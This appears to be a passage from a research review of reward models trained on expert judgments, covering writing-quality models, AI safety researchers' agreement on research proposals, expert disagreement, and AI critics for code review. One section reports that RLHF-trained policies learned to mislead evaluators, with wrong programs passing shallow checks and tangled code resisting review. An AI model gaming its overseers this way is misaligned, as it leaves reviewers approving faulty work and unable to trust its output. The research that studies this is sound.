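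The team trained two types of model on these items. The first is ModernBERT-Large, an encoder that condenses each paragraph into one vector and cannot generate text. For scalar items, a small added layer converts the vector into a number between 1 and 10, and training reduces the squared error. For pairwise items, the encoder reads both paragraphs together and compares their vectors to pick one.

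For the second, generative type, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to write the verdict or score, in some versions with a rationale. The editors had not recorded their reasons, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given five examples from two professional writers and generated the rationales. The encoder did better than all the generative versions despite being much smaller.

### The benchmark and the general models

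To test the models, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 judgments. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the best encoder, two general models from OpenAI, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

| Dataset | Judgments | What it compares | WQRM | Pangram | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | An author's paragraph and an AI imitation | 99.8 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 67.7 |
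| Art or Artifice | 144 | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | 80.6 | 72.6 | 56.2 | 85.4 |
| LAMP test set | 1,206 | AI paragraphs and their edited versions | 72.6 | 56.5 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| Style Mimic | 300 | An author's paragraph and an MFA student's imitation | 67.3 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | Two AI responses, judged by ordinary users | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.4 | 59.6 |
| Average | | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 40.9 | 64.3 |

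The 74.3% average weights the five datasets equally, while weighting every judgment equally gives 70.0%. Experts voted on the pairs in only two of the datasets, Art or Artifice and the LAMP test set. In Synthetic Mirror and Style Mimic, the labels are based on the assumption that the established author's paragraph is better.

Most general models of the time did no better than guessing. DeepSeek-R1 scored 46.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 51.7%. GPT-4o fell below 50% largely because it chose the AI imitation over the author's paragraph more than 90% of the time. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised its average only to 54.3%. An earlier Skywork reward model scored 60.5%, compared with 93% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

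In later tests, newer models did somewhat better than chance. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that language models used as judges picked the preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, and that reasoning models had no clear advantage. In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with professional screenwriters on 60% of story pairs and Claude-4-Sonnet on 62%.

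*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, picking the best of four stories, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o got 66.3% right and Gemini-2.5-Pro 56.8%. But other language models had voted on many of the answers before English-major students checked them, which may favour judges with preferences similar to those models'. With one prompting method, a judge was right 94% of the time when language models wrote all four stories, and 54% when a human wrote the best one. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so models released in 2026 may do better.

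### AI style or writing quality?

In every LAMP pair, the rejected paragraph is unedited language model output, and the preferred one has been edited by a person. A reward model could rank nearly all the pairs correctly by learning to spot AI style, without learning anything else about good writing.

Pangram, an AI-text detector that was not trained to judge quality, scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror, so WQRM's 99.8% there is no evidence that it can judge quality. Without that dataset, WQRM averages 67.9%, o3 63.5% and Pangram 56.2%, and WQRM's lead over o3 shrinks from 10 points to about 4.

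WQRM still beats the detector Pangram by 16 points on the LAMP test set, which shows that WQRM learned something Pangram does not measure. But Pangram is designed to tell AI text from human text, and the LAMP paragraphs are AI text with varying amounts of editing. A reward model that measured AI style more finely could also do well on them.

Style Mimic is a cleaner test because people wrote both paragraphs. WQRM chose the established author's paragraph over the student's in 67.3% of cases. The 300 judgments are 150 pairs shown in both orders, and a result that high on 150 pairs is very unlikely to be luck, so the best model did learn something besides AI detection. But training on the edits did not reliably produce this result. Five of the seven Llama versions, trained on the same paragraphs, scored below 50%, and the lowest chose the established author's paragraph only 35.6% of the time.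 One possible reason is that MFA writers had edited every preferred paragraph in LAMP, so these models may have learned to favour the way MFA students write. GPT-4o matched WQRM's 67.3% with five examples in its prompt and no training on the edits.

Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that WQRM is not fully able to reward better human writing, since it was trained only on edited AI text. For a later analysis, they added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each scored 7.5, to the training data. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models medians of 4.8 to 6.6 when the prompts contained little detail. But the researchers assigned the new scores by reputation, which ties high scores even more closely to human authorship.

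WQRM did no better than guessing on an outside test, Xia and colleagues' benchmark, where it picked the best of four stories 24.0% of the time. In 509 of the 1,133 cases, the right answer was the only human-written story, so a perfect AI detector would have scored at least 44.9%. Neither WQRM's ability to recognise AI text nor whatever it had learned about quality therefore carried over well from literary paragraphs to these stories.

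Xia and colleagues had the same problem in their own training. They first trained a reward model on pairs that ranked a human-written story above an AI one, and it scored below 30% on their benchmark. They suspect it relied on superficial differences in language. They replaced those pairs with ones in which language models wrote both texts but only one model was given the human version. Their final model, which also learned from several other kinds of pairs, reached 75.0%. LAMP is less prone to this problem because the two versions of a paragraph share much of their wording.

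AI style and bad writing are not the same thing. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), expert writers marked passages that read as "slop", meaning generic, low-quality text. They marked some in human-written news articles too, and according to the paper, plenty of AI text does not read that way. A test that paired dull human writing with good AI writing would separate the two better than anything in the WQRM benchmark.

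### Choosing among revisions

Chakrabarty and colleagues used WQRM to choose among finished revisions, not to train a policy. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the LAMP edits to list the weak phrases in a draft, propose replacements and write out the revised text. They then took 100 AI-written drafts of fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy and generated 20 revisions of each, which they scored with WQRM.

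Nine professional writers recruited through MFA programs ranked sets of three texts, with three writers judging each set. Each set contained a draft, its highest-scoring revision, and a revision chosen at random from those that scored at least as high as the draft. With 1 being the best, the average ranks were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random revision and 1.58 for the highest-scoring one, so most of the improvement came from selecting the revision with the highest score.

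The writers and WQRM preferred the same text in 66% of all pairs, and in 72.2% of pairs where WQRM's scores differed by more than one point. Individual writers' agreement with WQRM rose from 55% when the gap was half a point or less to 80% when it was more than three points.

Language models had written all the texts, so WQRM could not succeed here by picking out human writing. It could have chosen the revisions with the fewest AI mannerisms. If that explains the result, professional writers dislike those mannerisms, and removing them is a real improvement. A reward based on them would stop being useful once a policy no longer produced them.

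Picking from 20 revisions is also a mild test of a reward model, since the editing model would sometimes have written the winning revision anyway. Reinforcement learning allows far more reward hacking.

### Training a policy on writing rewards

Li and colleagues, at Alibaba, trained a policy on a learned writing reward. They began with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters, far fewer than the 43,827 pairs that the LitBench dataset drew from Reddit. The screenwriters gave only verdicts, and the team used Gemini-2.5-Pro to generate the reasoning. They kept the pairs where the model agreed with the screenwriters whichever story came first, which left about 1,400, roughly a third.

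The team trained a generative reward model on these examples, then trained it further with GRPO, giving it +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The GRPO stage used the remaining screenwriter pairs and additional pairs on which several language models agreed unanimously. According to an appendix, the preference data came mainly from language models, so it is unclear how much the screenwriters contributed to the final reward model's training.

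The reward model matched screenwriters' labels on 68.3% of 500 new pairs, compared with 54.1% for a scalar Bradley–Terry model built from the same 32-billion-parameter language model.

Li and colleagues used the generative reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter policy. For each prompt, they picked one of the policy's generated stories at random as a reference. Every other story earned +1 if the reward model ranked it above the reference and −1 if not. This scoring discards the size of the difference, as does the usual method that *RRC* criticised.

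People then compared stories for 300 new prompts:

| Opponent of the trained policy | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same policy before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A policy trained on the Bradley–Terry reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

These are large gains in human preference, but Li and colleagues do not say that the people judging the stories were screenwriters. The advantage over the Bradley–Terry reward is also less impressive than it looks, because that reward model's accuracy was close to chance. The comparisons cover only fully trained policies, so they cannot show whether the reward and the readers' preferences began to diverge during training.

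Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, also trained policies with a reward model for writing, but they used no human preferences to train the reward model. They had a language model answer a writing instruction with all its requirements, such as a word limit or a set tone, and then answer versions with some requirements removed. They treated the first answer as preferred. The only human annotators were three people with computer science backgrounds, who helped sort the tasks and ranked responses for the evaluation.

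Training on this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench, a benchmark of professional and creative writing tasks, from 57.0 to 64.4. Training with a prompted language model as the judge instead raised it to 62.1. The reward measures how well a text follows the instructions, but a story can follow all of them and still be full of clichés.

In *RLMR* (2025), a policy trained only on whether it met the stated constraints improved at following instructions, from 74.78% to 83.94% on one benchmark, but its writing quality score fell from 6.14 to 5.73. Human evaluators rated a policy trained only on a writing reward model lower on both instruction following and content than one trained on the two rewards together.

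## How far AI safety researchers agree on proposals

A reward model trained on experts' choices can only learn preferences that the experts share to some degree. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent harm from AI systems, to judge which proposed research projects were better. The team recorded how often other researchers agreed with those judgements at each stage. TASTE is a benchmark for testing models, and the team did not train a reward model on it, but a reward model for planning research would need labels of this kind.

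### Two rounds of scoring

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the proposals. The team started from 93 projects that full-time researchers had proposed for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. The model inferred a question that might have prompted each project, and the team added some questions of its own, then kept 45 in total. The model generated 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automated selection cut these to three per question, leaving 135 proposals of a few hundred words each.

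Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, with four assigned to each question. Each researcher read the question's three proposals side by side, gave each an overall score from 1 (a typical language model idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time researcher), and reported weak, medium or strong confidence for the question. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

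The two pairs never discussed a question with each other, so each could serve as a check on the other. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair and counted how often they preferred the same proposal. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The number of comparisons is in brackets.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
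|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Across all labels, researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion, barely more than chance, and discussion did not raise this. Among strong-confidence judgments, about a fifth of the total, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after, but with so few comparisons the increase could easily be due to luck.

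Baig and colleagues also averaged each confident researcher's first scores with their partner's, which gave 57% agreement on 44 comparisons. They take this as a sign that discussion does more than average the partners' scores. That may be right, but one person supplied 30 of the 58 confident preferences in the breakdown by researcher, and that person's agreement with the other pair rose only from 59% to 62%. Most of the improvement came from the other 28 preferences, given by six people.

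### What the filter leaves out

For the final benchmark, the team kept only strong-confidence judgments made after discussion, and only where the two proposals' scores differed by at least 2 points. Among proposals for the same question, requiring the 2-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 comparisons. The team therefore added pairs of proposals for different questions, with both proposals in a pair scored by the same researcher. In the same-question pairs, often no single researcher had scored both proposals, so the team drew each proposal's score from someone who had scored that proposal.

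The initial set had 166 pairs of proposals, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals. Other researchers agreed with the labels 77% of the time on the 85 pairs without a tie. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Without the four most frequent proposals, only 52 pairs remain and agreement falls to about 70%. A single researcher set 38 of the 92 labels.

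Four researchers comparing three proposals in pairs on each of 45 questions make up to 540 judgments. Only 19 met both conditions. The others were ties, narrow preferences or judgments made with less than strong confidence.

The discussions give some idea of what the filter removes. The team had a language model classify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements. In 37% of them, the cause was a misreading, confusing text, ignorance of earlier work, or uncertainty about how well a proposal answered the question. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations about how well a technique would work, or gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. The filter probably removes many disagreements about whether a technique will work, because rereading a proposal can correct a misreading but won't necessarily settle those.

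A reward model needs to be able to rank responses of similar quality, because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, and these will often be close. In TASTE, 74 of the 92 pairs compare proposals for different questions, and the researcher rated the two proposals in every pair at least 2 points apart on a five-point scale. A reward model could do well on these pairs and still rank responses no better than chance during most of the training.

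### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement between researchers is lower than their accuracy would be, if accuracy means anything here. Suppose that one proposal in every pair is truly better and that each researcher picks it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

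At 68% agreement, the square root is 0.6 and *q* is 0.8. The last column of the table shows how often a majority of three such researchers would be right.

| Agreement | Accuracy of one researcher | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 68% |
| 68% | 80% | 90% |
| 77% | 87% | 95% |
| 83% | 91% | 98% |

On these assumptions, disagreement is noise that a developer can remove by hiring more raters. A model could also exceed the 77%, because one that always picked the better proposal would match one researcher's labels 87% of the time.

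The formula assumes that both researchers are equally accurate. In TASTE, the first researcher had to be strongly confident, but the ones who checked the label could have any level of confidence. If their accuracies are *q*₁ and *q*₂, the relation becomes

$$2A-1 = (2q_1-1)(2q_2-1)$$

An agreement rate of 53% implies that the average researcher is right 62% of the time. If the checkers were also right 62% of the time on the selected pairs, they would agree with even a perfect first researcher on only 62% of them, which is less than the 68% that the team measured and much less than 77%. The figures are noisy, but the most likely explanation is that the selected pairs were easier, so the checkers did better on them too. Strong confidence may therefore depend more on how easy the pair is than on the researcher's skill.

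The researchers' errors may not be independent either. The researchers came from a fellowship programme and a research centre in the same small field. If they favour the same fashionable technique, they will agree about proposals that use it whether or not those proposals are better, and the formula will overstate their accuracy.

The biggest assumption is that a true preference exists. Suppose that in every pair, one proposal is more important and the other more tractable, and that 80% of researchers always choose the more important one while 20% always choose the more tractable one. Two researchers picked at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is again 68%, even though nobody makes a mistake.

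A reward model trained on such labels cannot distinguish errors from differences in values. In both cases 80% of the labels favour one proposal, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a score difference of ln 4, or about 1.39. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty then magnifies that difference until the policy almost always writes the favoured kind of proposal. This is good if the other 20% of labels were mistakes. But if they came from researchers with different values, the policy will almost never write a proposal those researchers would have picked.

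Having the same researcher judge the same pair again after a long break could help show whether disagreement comes from random error or from different values. Someone who errs at random 20% of the time would repeat their earlier verdict in 68% of cases, while someone with a fixed set of values would repeat it every time. The second scores in TASTE can't be used for this because the researchers gave them after a discussion.

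### Experts with different standards

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry score business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. About three months later, they scored some of the proposals again. Of these repeat scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. The sample may have been as small as eight scores, since all three percentages are multiples of one eighth, and a one-point shift need not change which proposal an expert prefers. Still, the result is some evidence that experts do not apply a perfectly fixed standard.

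The best evidence for differences in values comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

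The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, and under a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about responses on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

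Reliability was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response states the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while another's scores averaged 3.8. Interviews showed that both understood the task but applied different, clear rules. The stricter psychiatrist gave high scores only to responses that said outright that they came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a response recommended professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

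These figures probably overstate the difficulty for preference labels, because this version of the intraclass correlation counts differences in strictness as disagreement. A psychiatrist who always scores one point lower than a colleague will lower the correlation, but the two would choose the same response from every pair, so the difference would not affect a reward model trained on their choices. Preference pairs would help less with boundaries, because the strict psychiatrist gave nearly every response the same score and would have had little basis for choosing.

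Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped. They argue that long discussions may push experts to conform, that at least one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible standard to reach agreement, and that there may be no right answer. The design of TASTE allows a partial test of the worry about conformity. If partners merely talk each other into the same opinion, their revised scores should agree no better with outside researchers' scores. Across all labels, agreement with outside researchers did not improve, and among confident labels the improvement was too small to be sure of.

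Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before they start rating, so that developers can keep the ratings from each approach separate instead of averaging them. Developers would then have to decide which approach the reward model should follow. Three psychiatrists are enough to show that experts' approaches differ, but far too few to show how common each approach is.

### How well prompted models predict the researchers

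Baig and colleagues also tested whether general language models could predict the researchers' preferences without training. They gave 19 models the researchers' instructions and two proposals, and asked which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. They presented the proposals in both orders, with and without the original question, and averaged the answers. Accuracy ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 77% for other researchers.

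With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would be expected to reach about 60% by luck. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as the team let it reason longer. The newest model tested came out in July 2026, so later ones may do better.

The models did worst at comparing proposals for the same question, which is the comparison GRPO would need. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it was right on 69% of the pairs from different questions but only 31% of the 18 pairs from the same question. The instructions told raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, because all of them answered it well enough, but the models' written justifications showed that they often did. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question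 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

Adding examples of the researchers' scores and comments to the models' instructions raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54%, but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' justifications suggest that they often picked up crude rules about which techniques each researcher liked. One model wrote that a researcher tended to mark down projects that relied on synthetic data, and counted this against a new proposal. Such a rule can match a researcher's past scores without being the reason for them. A reward model trained on a few hundred labels could learn the same kind of shortcut.

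A model that scores low on TASTE may still be good at research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) judged models by results, scoring them on how much computing they needed to match a human expert. Each model designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent ran them. Over eight problems, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

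Proposals are harder to test this way because someone has to carry them out first. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) instead compared proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This method avoids collecting preferences, but it counts a good idea as a failure if nobody published it that year.

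### Training on expert labels

Lin and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to predict each expert's exact scores for the business proposals. Averaged over the nine experts, the model was right 16% of the time with no examples, 27% with a few examples in the prompt, and 33% after fine-tuning separately on each expert's scores.

Lin and colleagues also tried model editing, which changes a small part of a network directly. Adding the experts' written criteria to the information used for the edit lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' knowledge is tacit, or that the criteria were partly rationalizations, since the experts wrote them after scoring. But accuracy was low throughout, and a larger model might make better use of the criteria.

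Training worked much better on narrow financial tasks. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the investment firm Bridgewater, in collaboration with the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, on six tasks that investors do daily, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor and finding where the boilerplate in an email begins. Five leading models averaged about 48% accuracy with a plain description of each task and 77% with instructions that the firm's experts had helped to write. Bridgewater then trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which reached 84.7%, compared with 78.2% for the best prompted model. Most of the improvement came from the written instructions, but training reduced the remaining errors by 30%.

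Bridgewater's training labels first came from non-expert contractors, and many were wrong. To find the errors cheaply, the team trained a model on the labels and had it label the same examples. Where the model's answer differed from the original label, Bridgewater paid one of its experts to decide. TASTE discards contested cases instead. Bridgewater's procedure can still miss mistakes that the contractors made consistently, because the model will have learned them too.

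An expert can settle a disputed label here because the task is to reproduce one firm's standard. Su and colleagues describe the tasks as trivial for investors, though investors struggle to explain their decisions. Each document has one correct label, so GRPO can score outputs against the labels without a separate reward model. The team did not report how often Bridgewater's experts agree with one another, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining 15% is model error and how much is disagreement among investors.

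## Code reviewers who miss errors, and critics trained to help them

When several programmers review a program and all miss the same bug, their labels agree, so the labels don't reveal the mistake in the way that they reveal AI safety researchers' disagreement about a proposal. Hiring more raters of the same kind will not correct the labels, and a reward model that fits them more closely copies the mistake more exactly. Training a policy on that model's scores then rewards it for producing errors that reviewers overlook.

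### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks where they could check the evaluators' verdicts (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In the first, a policy read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark that tests each program on an average of 34 inputs.

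The team hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students with Python experience to judge the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, could run the programs on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after reinforcement learning.

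For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on earlier evaluators' judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. They had too few human judgments to train one for programs. In a pilot, evaluators had written roughly two simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts and 0.49 between actual correctness and the verdicts.

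| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier evaluators' judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The trained policy's wrong programs often passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while the starting policy's wrong programs usually failed the first. One wrong program from the trained policy passed four tests from its evaluator but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The trained policy also wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled code, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of following the logic.

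The reading results are much weaker evidence than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passage. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, only to sound correct. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model and switching to a newer starting model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

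A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that many developers have to shorten inputs, and that they withheld the passage on purpose because people with limited time cannot check a long text either. This fairly describes some labelling, but a developer who wanted expert labels would give the experts the text.

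The programming result is better supported. The code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This alone could have encouraged dense programs, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill or time, so their experiment does not show how experts with an hour per program would have done. The evaluators spent an average of 558 of the 600 seconds allowed on each of the trained policy's programs, and many probably needed longer. The reward also imitated very shallow checking. When the team rewarded programs only for passing every test, the policy's wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. More thorough experts would therefore have caught some of these errors and provided a better reward. But the effect requires only that reviewers regularly miss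 some kind of error, and experienced programmers with more time still miss many errors.

### Training a critic on bugs that people inserted

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's contractors missed many of the bugs that other contractors had hidden in code. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, by their own account, and took about fifty minutes to review each piece of code. They could run the code and look things up. The paper attributes the missed bugs mostly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as an unfamiliar library, and to the difficulty of the bugs.

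McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to help. It reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer, and comments on what is wrong with them. The training data came from a procedure they call tampering:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
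3. The contractor compares three critiques written by models with their own description. They rate whether each one mentions the bug, misses other serious problems, includes trivial complaints or invents problems, and how good it is overall.
4. The team trains a reward model to predict the overall rankings, and trains the critic with PPO to raise its score.

When no bug is known in advance, a contractor has to review the code before comparing two critiques of it. The contractor may be unable to tell whether an obscure claim about a library is true, and may miss a serious bug that both critiques also miss. When a bug is known, the contractor only has to read the critiques to see which one mentions it, so the label depends much less on the contractor's own ability to find bugs, which was the weak point. Contractors agreed most often on whether a critique mentioned the known bug. They also agreed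 more on which critique was better overall when they had a description of an inserted bug than when they compared critiques of ordinary faulty code.

Critics trained without the tampered code did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that less consistent comparisons produced a worse reward model. They graded these critics only automatically, using GPT-4.

Experts in other fields could use the same method. A psychologist could add one piece of dangerous advice to a good reply and then compare critiques of it. This would work less well for fiction, where readers may not agree that the inserted sentence is a flaw. Inserted errors also differ from natural ones. OpenAI's inserted errors were more severe and harder to find than the errors people had caught in ordinary ChatGPT answers. Before any search over critiques, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare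 among the inserted ones.

### Bugs found and problems invented

In code with inserted bugs, CriticGPT found many more bugs than the contractors did, and contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The advantage was smaller on natural bugs that a person had already caught once, where contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique in 62.8% of comparisons. They preferred critiques by a contractor working with CriticGPT to those by a contractor alone in 60.4% of comparisons.

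The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. In the teams, a contractor started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The teams covered about as many serious problems as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs, though still more than people working without the critic. Contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they mainly filtered the critic's output.

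A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug and also more likely to contain a false claim. To control this trade-off, the team generated 28 critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a setting the developer chooses. Suppose one critique comments on two passages and scores 1.5, and another comments on five and scores 0.9. With λ at 0.1 the totals are 1.7 and 1.4, so the short critique wins. With λ at 0.3 they are 2.1 and 2.4, and the long one wins. The four settings that the team tried gave between two and five comments on average. At any given rate of invented problems, the teams of contractor and critic covered more of the serious problems than the critic did at any setting.

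McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would produce the best labels, because they would have to collect a separate set of labels and train a policy for each setting to find out. They never trained a code-writing policy on labels made with the critic's help, and they warn that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own.

In the experiment closest to real preference labelling, critiques did not significantly help contractors pick which of two solutions to a hard competition problem was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run any code. The team had sampled many solutions to find pairs this difficult but generated only one critique for each solution, which may be why the critic missed the bugs.

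OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. It has access to the whole codebase and can run programs. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how they set the trade-off for it. A comment should appear only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F > 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

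Here *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the time a real bug would have wasted, *V* is the time it takes to check the comment, and *F* is the further time a false alarm wastes. If a real bug would waste 60 minutes, a check takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10, a comment is worth showing when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If the check takes 30 minutes, the threshold rises to 57%. Trębacz and colleagues therefore made this reviewer cautious about commenting, but let the automatic checks used in training be oversensitive because nobody has to read each alarm.

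Programmers revised the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written by OpenAI's coding agent and 53% of its comments on changes written by people. These figures are encouraging, but programmers can also act on mistaken comments, and the figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

### When help turns into deference

A critic improves labels only if people can tell its good advice from its bad. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by having paid, non-specialist online raters judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and individual raters on 75.1%. People did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the team studied which kind of help worked on those.

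Showing raters only the search results and the quotations the fact-checker had selected raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the fact-checker's verdict was correct. Where the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% without help. When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they were right 86% of the time if the verdict was correct, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters if it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The best system overall reached 91.3% accuracy by using the fact-checker's confident verdicts and sending the remaining sentences to groups of raters who saw only the evidence.

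The benefit disappeared as the raters gained practice. In a later round, their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them on the hard sentences, and seeing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Practised raters are still not experts, but this is a reason to test an assistant on the specialists who will use it rather than assume that what helps novices will help them too. The advantage of showing evidence may help explain why Skywork's annotators labelled better with a search engine, although they could also get help from language models.

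Deference is harder to detect when a task has no answer key. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled texts for subjective tasks. Those who saw a language model's suggestions adopted them so often that the distribution of labels shifted toward the model's. They were no faster, but they felt more confident. Models also appeared far more accurate when judged against these labels than against labels from unaided workers. A developer could easily mistake the higher accuracy for evidence that the labels had improved.

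The same may happen in expert work, though the evidence is slight. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper based on the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This could be chance, since there was only one paper and four ratings, but a shared critique could plausibly make experts agree more without making them more accurate. Their agreement would then hide honest disagreement like that among the researchers judging proposals.

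Asking annotators to judge the work before they see a model's output can limit its influence on them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers' attributes from text, showed annotators the model's output only after they had recorded their own judgment. This preserved an independent label and still let annotators use the output to notice things they had overlooked. *Counsel* (2026), which evaluated AI agents' work, reduced the amount of human review by having annotators check only the runs where an AI judge had flagged an error. Annotators could reject false alarms, but nobody reviewed the runs where every judge had missed the problem.

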